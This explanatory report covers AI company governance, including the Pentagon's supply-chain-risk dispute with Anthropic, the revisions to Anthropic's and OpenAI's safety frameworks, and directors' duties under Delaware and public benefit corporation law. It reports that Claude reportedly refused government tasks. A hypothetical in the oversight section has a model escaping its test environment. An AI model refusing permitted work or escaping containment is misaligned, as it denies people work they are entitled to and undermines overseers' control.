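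The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

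In September, the court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use the same ability to block work the Pentagon believed its contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

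The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court also cited times when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

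The technical controls that made Anthropic's limits effective therefore became evidence against it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, ABC News reported. Her distinction is sensible because the military can plan around a restriction it knows about, but not secret sabotage. But the majority also had a real concern. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

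On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

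Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear Anthropic's case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses the panel's ruling in this case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

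### Should elected officials set the limits?

Trump said in February that the US would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights, according to WFMD. The serious argument behind the insult is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander might discover during an operation that the software would not carry out a lawful order.

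In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects, on practical grounds, to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses of it.

Amodei replied in his February statement that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, the company was only choosing which uses of its product to support. He pointed out that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Rules written when an analyst could follow a few dozen people may give little protection once software can follow everyone.

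The government's argument is a good reason to find another supplier but a poor one to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, because a company that risks its other customers by refusing isn't really free to decline. The argument would be stronger if only one company could supply a suitable model, since its refusal would amount to a veto over national policy. But OpenAI and xAI were both willing to supply the Pentagon.

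### Who can amend the safety policy?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Version 3.4 of the policy requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what has changed.

This makes the policy harder to change than an ordinary launch plan, which the chief executive and the RSO can approve without the board. But the same two people propose changes to the policy that restricts their decisions, and the trust has no veto. A Risk Report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing needs the trust's approval, yet the board could delete that requirement after only consulting the trust. The trustees could respond by replacing the directors they elect, but the new rule might already be in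 force by then.

OpenAI's chief executive has more freedom to change safety rules than Anthropic's, because Anthropic needs its board's agreement before it loosens a rule. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation. That recommendation follows the same procedure as one about a launch, so the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The board can reverse it but doesn't have to approve it first.

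### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The commitment always had an exception, which grew. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many people believed the promise was firmer than it was.

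Version 3.0 removed the commitment itself. Anthropic argued that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those results did not prove that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

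Anthropic also thought it might be unable to build some future safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would help by the time it needed such protection, but they had moved slowly. It could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it said this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

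According to GovAI, Anthropic also said it made the change because a promise to pause can discourage honesty. Staff have a reason to decide that a model hasn't reached a threshold if declaring that it has might stop development.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, researchers at GovAI, worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, but they did not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

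Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive after studying the new policy. They preferred a company that admitted its limits to one that maintained a promise it wouldn't honor, and they valued the new Risk Reports. But they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. This criticism is strong because Anthropic's directors could vote before a launch whatever its rivals did, even if competition explains why the company won't promise to stop.

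The new policy commits Anthropic to match its competitors' overall reduction of risk, even if that means delaying its own models. The commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If even one of these competitors can't make that argument, Anthropic is not bound by the commitment.

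Anthropic can still choose to pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause even when its written commitments didn't require it to, and in November it postponed a training run. A voluntary pause may protect the public as well as a required one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end it without breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI kept its requirement for safeguards, but it may relax them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would then do less to reduce the risk. Even then, it must remain more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

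For example, OpenAI might have a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests when a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks 40%. If OpenAI only had to stay more protective than the rival, it could drop to 41%. The condition on overall risk should prevent such a large reduction, because the weaker filter would give OpenAI's many users another source of dangerous help. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

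The exception also has no end date. If the rival repaired its filter a month later, the framework would not explicitly require OpenAI to restore its own. Because the exception is already part of the framework, OpenAI can use it without an amendment.

OpenAI's approach is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's because OpenAI has to confirm that a particular release has happened and publicly acknowledge its response. Critics can then ask which model OpenAI means and compare the safeguards. Anthropic's general argument about competition applies even when no rival has done anything new.

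### Lines that are hard or easy to change

A red line that is hard to change may not suit new facts. Anthropic used to expect its board to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance, but dropped this rule in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. If it had kept the rule, staff might have had to use an outdated test while they waited for the next board meeting.

A line that is easy to change has the opposite problem: the company can loosen it as soon as it becomes expensive to keep. Customers and employees then know what the company intends now, but can't rely on the line to hold at the next difficult decision.

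Companies can make some red lines harder to move than others. Staff should be able to replace a filter with a better one without asking the board. A ban on mass surveillance should be harder to change, because it depends on a view of how governments should treat people, which new test results will rarely affect. It also makes sense to let a company tighten a rule immediately but make it wait before loosening one.

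Anthropic's current rule allows it to publish a weaker policy on the day the policy takes effect. It could instead announce the change 90 days ahead and keep the old policy for any model already in training, so that nobody could weaken a rule to let next month's launch go ahead. But it would need a faster procedure, perhaps with the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, if an old restriction stopped hospitals from using a model to repair their systems during a cyberattack.

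Publishing the reasons for a change takes little effort and helps outsiders find weak arguments. Anthropic's explanation in February gave GovAI's researchers something specific to assess, though only after the company had made its decision. Reasons would be more useful if companies published them before the change and named the models or contracts that would benefit from it.

A red line is better protected when moving it requires consent from outside the company, because persuading the company's own managers is then not enough. Anthropic could give the trust a veto over any weakening of its policy. A government could hold a similar veto over rules that protect the public from dangerous models, but it is poorly placed to enforce limits on its own conduct, as the Pentagon dispute demonstrates. The veto holder would also have to keep using the veto when the red line became expensive for the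 company, as Anthropic's did when the government tried to cut the company off from defence contractors.

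## What do directors and executives owe shareholders when safety costs money?

Directors can usually delay a dangerous model without breaching their duties to shareholders, even if the delay costs billions of dollars. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, as are most large listed US companies, and Delaware's courts rarely second-guess directors who are honest, informed and free of conflicts of interest. The courts give the same protection to a board that decides to launch. Directors are in legal danger mainly if they ignore a serious risk or knowingly let the company break the law.

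### A delay that costs $3.2 billion

Suppose testers find that a finished model could help criminals attack power grids. Engineers need eight weeks to build a safeguard, and each week of delay costs the company $400 million in profit, or $3.2 billion in total. (For scale, Anthropic's revenue was about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, calculated from the figure in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).) The directors think the safeguard would cut the chance of a $400 billion disaster by one percentage point. By that estimate, the delay would prevent $4 billion in expected harm, which is more than it costs.

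Shareholders might still lose money from safety spending, because the company might not have to pay for all the harm that spending would prevent. Victims may be unable to trace an attack to the model, or a court may blame only the criminals. The company may also run out of money, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

| In billions of dollars | Company would bear all the harm | Company would bear $100 billion of the harm |
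|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay to shareholders | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected harm the company avoids | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Shareholders' net gain or loss | +0.8 | −2.2 |
| Expected harm outsiders avoid | 0 | 3.0 |
| Net gain for everyone | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The delay is worth the same to society in both columns. But if the company would bear only $100 billion of the harm, the benefit of the delay exceeds its cost only when the directors also count the harm to outsiders.

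### The duties in an ordinary company

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, so a director who votes to launch without looking at the test results may breach it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own, so a director who votes to launch because she is about to sell her shares breaches it.

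Courts apply these duties through the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Shareholders who sue have to rebut this presumption, and showing that the decision lost money isn't enough. Delaware courts find a breach of the duty of care only if directors were grossly negligent. Even then, directors seldom pay damages, because Delaware has let companies waive that liability in their charters since 1986, and most large companies do. A charter can't waive liability for disloyalty or bad faith.

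An Illinois case from 1968, *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, shows how much freedom the rule allows. A shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games, which other teams played to attract bigger crowds. Wrigley allegedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about how night games would affect the neighbourhood. The court dismissed the case, reasoning that a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team too.

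### What *Dodge v. Ford* and *eBay v. Newmark* forbid

People often cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision, as proof that companies must maximise profit. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company had tens of millions of dollars in cash. He wanted to build a huge new plant and sell cheaper cars, and said he hoped to spread the benefits of his industrial system to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares and had started a rival car company, sued for dividends.

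The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Henry Ford from building the plant, because judges "are not business experts". Ford probably lost over the dividend partly because he was so open about his motives. If he had testified that cheap cars would bring in more customers, which was true, the court would have had less reason to intervene.

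*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) matters more to AI companies because it is a Delaware decision. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled Craigslist, a classified-advertising site where most ads were free to post. eBay owned 28% of Craigslist and had started a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted measures that diluted eBay's stake and made it harder for eBay to sell its shares to a single buyer. They defended the sale restriction as a way to protect Craigslist's community-minded culture.

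The court struck down both measures. It held that directors who had chosen a for-profit company must promote its value "for the benefit of its stockholders". But eBay did not ask the court to make Craigslist charge for advertisements, and the site could keep running most of them for free. The decision therefore restricts directors who use their power against a shareholder and openly give a reason unrelated to shareholder value, but it doesn't require directors to take every opportunity to make money.

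If the company would bear all the harm, its board can easily justify the eight-week delay, because waiting leaves shareholders $800 million better off on average. If the company would bear only $100 billion, the board would repeat Ford's mistake by recording in the minutes that it was giving up $2.2 billion of the shareholders' money purely for the public's sake.

Directors can usually find an honest business reason instead. They might think a disaster would bring strict regulation, or that cautious customers such as banks will pay more for a model they trust. The delay would also pay for itself if the safeguard cut the chance of disaster by 3.2 percentage points instead of one. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, and a court would not redo the directors' estimate. But the directors have to believe the reason they give. If they invent one after deciding,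 and a shareholder obtains emails that show this, they could lose the rule's protection.

Shareholders might want the company to consider more than its own share of the harm. A pension fund that owns part of an AI company probably also owns part of the electricity companies, hospitals and shops that an attack would damage. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware court rejected a shareholder's argument that Meta's directors should consider such investors' other holdings. It held that directors owe duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company. The $3 billion saved elsewhere therefore doesn't count as a benefit to shareholders, even if many of them would receive some of it.

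### How a public benefit corporation differs

Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company "intended to produce a public benefit or public benefits" and to operate responsibly. The company's charter must name at least one such benefit. Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

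The directors can therefore openly count the $3 billion of harm to outsiders, without having to persuade themselves that avoiding it will bring shareholders revenue. The company's lawyers can advise them to record their real reason. If the company would bear all the harm, the legal form makes little difference, because waiting is already in the shareholders' interest.

But section 365 doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. It treats directors as having met their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That would also protect a board that launched immediately because it thought customers needed the model or because it doubted the 1% estimate. Directors don't have to give up their shares to count as disinterested, because under the statute owning shares creates a conflict of interest by itself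 only if it would at an ordinary company.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first tested this protection thoroughly in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, on 29 July 2026. The case involved MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students and was about to run short of cash. Two funds that already owned a quarter of its shares offered $20 million in a deal that would let them convert debt into shares and could raise their stake to about 85%. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 financing round. Holders of more than half the shares demanded a vote, but MPower's board committee approved the deal without one. The court dismissed every claim, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of the ruling, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

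The court also held that directors selling control of a public benefit corporation don't have the usual duty to focus on getting the best price. They "can and must balance" the three interests, according to another law firm's summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

Directors may be less safe than the ruling suggests, because the shareholders' complaint was weak. The shareholders conceded that the committee members were independent and that they couldn't show gross negligence. They also hadn't used their right to inspect the company's records before suing. Gibson Dunn warns that a higher court could disagree and recommends that boards keep a record of how they considered all three interests. Whether an AI company's board delays a model or launches it, the record should include the cost of delay, the test results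 and the people the model might harm.

The business judgment rule therefore leaves fairly little practical difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation when the decision is about a single delay. An ordinary board needs a reason connected to shareholders' interests, but it can usually find one. A public benefit corporation's board can say openly that it is acting to help outsiders, though it doesn't have to help them. The difference grows when the sacrifice is large, permanent and hard to describe as good for business, such as a decision never to sell a profitable model because its risks fall entirely on outsiders.

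The statute refers only to directors' decisions, so it does not expressly protect a chief executive who alone decides on a delay. This gives an executive a good reason to take such a costly decision to the board.

### Who can sue a public benefit corporation?

Only shareholders can sue directors for balancing the interests badly. Section 367 requires them to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A hospital damaged in a cyberattack could try to sue the company under ordinary liability law, but section 365 gives it no claim that the directors neglected its interests.

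Anthropic therefore became much easier to sue when it listed. A $2 million stake is about 0.00015% of Anthropic at a value of $1.3 trillion. OpenAI has not listed. If investors valued it at $1.4 trillion, the figure reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic's planned IPO* (2026), shareholders would need a combined stake of $28 billion to sue.

Making it easier for shareholders to sue doesn't necessarily help safety. Most people with $2 million of shares want the price to rise, so they have more reason to challenge an expensive delay than a reckless launch. A campaign group with wealthy supporters could buy enough shares to challenge a launch, but it would still have to overcome the legal protection for informed, disinterested directors.

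A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its progress towards its purpose at least once every two years. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) notes that the law doesn't require an independent audit of whether the company is keeping to that purpose. Delaware also abolished its supermajority requirement in 2020, so a public benefit corporation there can become an ordinary corporation with a majority vote unless its charter requires a larger one. xAI had given up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation by May 2024, according to a CNBC report.

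### What OpenAI's directors may consider

OpenAI's directors have less discretion over safety than the public benefit form normally allows. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities that operate in their states, each agreed not to object to the conversion in return for a set of commitments.

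Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's charter requires its board to consider only OpenAI's mission when dealing with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Other terms are meant to make this rule effective:

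- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's safety actions.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings, and must receive the information its directors get.
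- Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each.
- OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to change the company's mission or give up control.

The Delaware terms include the same rule about the mission and require advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

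Under these terms, OpenAI's directors can't weigh the $3.2 billion of profit lost to the eight-week delay against the risk for the shareholders' sake, whether the company would bear all the harm or only a quarter of it. If the delay instead cost $800 million a week, the total would be $6.4 billion, more than the $4 billion of expected harm it prevents. The directors of an ordinary company that would bear all the harm would then have a good financial reason to launch. The directors of a public benefit corporation could decide either way, but OpenAI's directors would need a reason based on the mission.

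A director could argue that the $6.4 billion would pay for safety research, or that the delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. The rule allows both arguments because they are about benefiting humanity, but they let commercial considerations back in. The rule still helps, because a director has to explain how the revenue would benefit humanity and can't just say that investors expect it.

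The terms also don't define a safety or security issue. Delaying a model that can attack power grids clearly involves one, and cutting the price of a chatbot used by teenagers might too, if they then spent much more time using it. The rule refers to the board and the committee, but under the Preparedness Framework the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on an ordinary launch. If no director reviews that decision, it isn't clear that the rule applies.

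It is also unclear how a Delaware court would reconcile a charter that forbids directors to consider shareholders' finances with a statute that requires them to balance those finances against other interests. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. That is reasonable, but courts have issued few rulings on public benefit corporations to support or contradict it.

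If OpenAI breaks its commitments, California's attorney general can take it to the state court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement alone. This gives the public an advocate, which Anthropic's balancing duty does not. But the attorney general has to find out about a breach first. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior company staff and half-yearly meetings with Foundation directors, which may be too infrequent to affect a launch planned for next week. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but still a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

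### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its board may not favour shareholders when their interests conflict with the public benefit or the interests of other affected people, CNA reported. It also said that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all of these interests. An investor who bought shares in November 2026 therefore had notice that the company might delay a model and that a lawsuit over the delay would probably fail.

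The company also avoided promising success. It used the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in the 318-page document but wrote that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. It doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so investors will depend on the share price for any gain.

The prospectus also warns that Anthropic may discover a model's abilities only after deployment and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). That risk gives directors a financial reason to test longer before a launch, and even an ordinary company's board could cite it.

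None of this commits Anthropic to put safety first. A prospectus tells investors what a company might do, and lawyers include many warnings to protect the company from claims that it misled people. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down in the filing how much it was willing to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI might rethink their safeguards if Chinese competitors' models answer whatever customers ask, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

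Anthropic's directors could also count revenue twice. In 2023, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described the founders' belief that leading on safety depends on commercial success. If directors share that belief, they would count the $3.2 billion cost of a delay as both a loss to shareholders and a setback for the company's purpose, so waiting would look worse than it does in the table. OpenAI's directors can make a similar argument about the mission, but they can't also count the loss to shareholders.

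Dario Amodei made a stronger promise on the day the shares began trading. He wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors could cite this against him if the company rushed a model and the share price then collapsed. But US courts often dismiss claims based on broad statements of good intentions, so the promise may matter more for his reputation than in court.

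OpenAI has not published a comparable document. It confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a share sale to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and later postponed the sale. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). OpenAI will have to publish a prospectus before it markets the shares. Investors will presumably read there that directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests at all in safety decisions, which is a blunter warning than Anthropic's.

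### When ignoring safety breaches a duty to shareholders

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but not their failure to find out that a decision is needed. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out a duty of oversight in *Caremark* (1996), after the healthcare company Caremark paid about $250 million over claims that it had illegally paid doctors to refer patients. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about serious risks, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a director who violates either requirement breaches the duty of loyalty, so the company's charter can't waive the damages.

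Shareholders rarely won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, laid off over a third of its staff and needed emergency funding. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes did not show that managers had passed on the warnings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and that directors couldn't satisfy their duty by leaving it entirely to managers.

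Boeing's shareholders made a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the case to go ahead, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. If the directors had discussed safety regularly but still made an honest mistake, they might have avoided the case.

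Neglecting safety can breach a duty to shareholders even when the worst harm falls on other people, because it can also cost shareholders money. Blue Bell's owners lost much of their investment, and Boeing lost billions of dollars while its aircraft were grounded. An AI company could suffer similar losses from lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions if its model helped criminals shut down a power grid.

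In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The court held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings.

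For AI companies, the McDonald's decision matters most for the technology chief and the head of safety. Suppose the technology chief learns that a model has repeatedly escaped its test environment and decides not to tell the chief executive because the launch is two weeks away. The technology chief may have breached a duty to shareholders even if no director hears about it. Officers are also more exposed to damages than directors. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies waive some of officers' liability, but not when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, as they do in oversight cases.

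But an AI company can meet the minimum fairly easily. A board with a safety committee, regular reports and minutes has made the effort that Blue Bell's directors allegedly did not. If its directors study the evidence about the power-grid model and launch anyway, the duty of oversight probably won't help a shareholder who thinks they were wrong. The shareholder would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, for example by deliberately ignoring a warning.

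The duty is also weaker where the company breaks no law. In an attack discovered in December 2020, Russian hackers used SolarWinds' software to get into its customers' computers. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022 because the directors had assigned the subject to committees, and the shareholders had not shown that the company had broken a law or that the directors had acted in bad faith. An AI company's worst disaster might resemble the SolarWinds attack much more than contaminated ice cream, because criminals would be using its product against other people. New AI laws could strengthen the duty by making some safety failures illegal.

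If launching the model would be illegal, the calculation about the delay no longer applies. Directors can't justify the launch on the grounds that a $50 million fine would cost less than $3.2 billion of lost profit. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose mine had exploded and killed 29 people, the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law breach their duty of loyalty, even if the company profits.

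Oversight lawsuits come after the harm, and any damages normally go to the company instead of the victims. They improve safety mainly by giving directors a personal reason to ask for test results and record how they responded.

### Pressures the law doesn't remove

Directors may find it hard to wait even when the law allows it. The timing of share sales can add to the pressure on employees paid in shares. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's employees, other than its founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days. Many people at the company may therefore hope for a high price in mid-May 2027. A tester who finds a serious problem in April would bring bad news to colleagues who are about to sell.

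The board could reduce this pressure by granting shares to the people who approve launches and barring them from selling for several years. They would then lose money along with other shareholders if a model caused a disaster after launch. But long holding periods don't help much with a harm the company would never have to pay for, since the share price wouldn't reflect it.

Funding needs make repeated delays harder to afford than a single one. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so a $3.2 billion delay would use about 2.4% of that. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic cannot cancel many of these contracts, while many of its customers can stop buying at any time. At $400 million a week,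 a year of delays would cost $20.8 billion, and some of those customers might switch to a rival permanently.

OpenAI still has to persuade private investors to fund it. Business Standard reported that in October 2026 OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion and told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. That gives its executives a reason to want another launch before the next funding round. But OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only a few weeks earlier, and existing investors were still in talks to contribute, so withholding one model evidently did not drive them all away.

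Fiduciary duties don't oblige employees to stay, either. California, where both companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Engineers frustrated by a long delay can move to a rival within weeks, and safety researchers can leave if the company launches too soon.

A buyer could take over the company and replace its cautious directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in a Boston 25 News report that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he would run the site badly. Delaware law gives boards more freedom than this suggests to reject a bid and stay independent, but once an ordinary company's directors decide to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price. The directors of a public benefit corporation can choose a lower bid from a more careful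 buyer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger defences than this. A buyer of Anthropic would need the support of its founders, who hold most of the general votes, and a buyer of OpenAI would need the written approval of the OpenAI Foundation. These defences work only while the founders and the Foundation want to use them.

People who keep their formal powers after a sale may find that they can achieve little with them. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the following year, and sales there continued. A paper described by Fortune uses the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that people charged with protecting a company's mission will hurt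 investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. OpenAI's directors ran a similar risk in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

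## What do AI laws require companies to settle about responsibility?

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States let a developer choose who approves a dangerous model. They mostly require the developer to write down its arrangements and, in some cases, to follow them. The most detailed guidance on who should do what is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

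### Four jobs in the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how to meet those duties. The drafters of its safety and security chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the online collection *AI Act Documents*.

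Under Measure 8.1, companies that sign the Code promise to define who is responsible for these risks at every level, from the board to operational teams. They can choose their own arrangement, but the Code describes one that meets the requirement and resembles the three lines of defence that banks use.

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A risk or audit committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
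| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Head of research or head of product, who passes parts of the job to operational managers |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the risk owners, checks their work and conducts risk assessments | Chief risk officer, or a vice-president for the safety framework |
| Assurance | Tells the board or other independent body whether the whole system is adequate | Chief audit executive, head of internal audit or a sub-committee |

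Under the Code, the executive who does the monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that could produce the risk. Anthropic has signed the Code. If Jared Kaplan is still both its chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), he doesn't meet this requirement. Anthropic could make him a risk owner and give the monitoring to someone else, or try to persuade regulators that a different arrangement works just as well.

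None of the four jobs includes the power to stop a launch. Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, but each company chooses who makes that judgement. A chief executive could overrule the chief risk officer before every launch, and the company would still have filled the post correctly.

Measure 8.2 requires the board and senior executives to oversee whether the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code sets no minimum amounts, so a company can argue about what is enough. But OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power the company promised it, and a board following this measure would have had a reason to ask why.

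Under Measure 8.3, signatories commit to a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A survey could alert directors to a problem that nobody wants to report under their own name.

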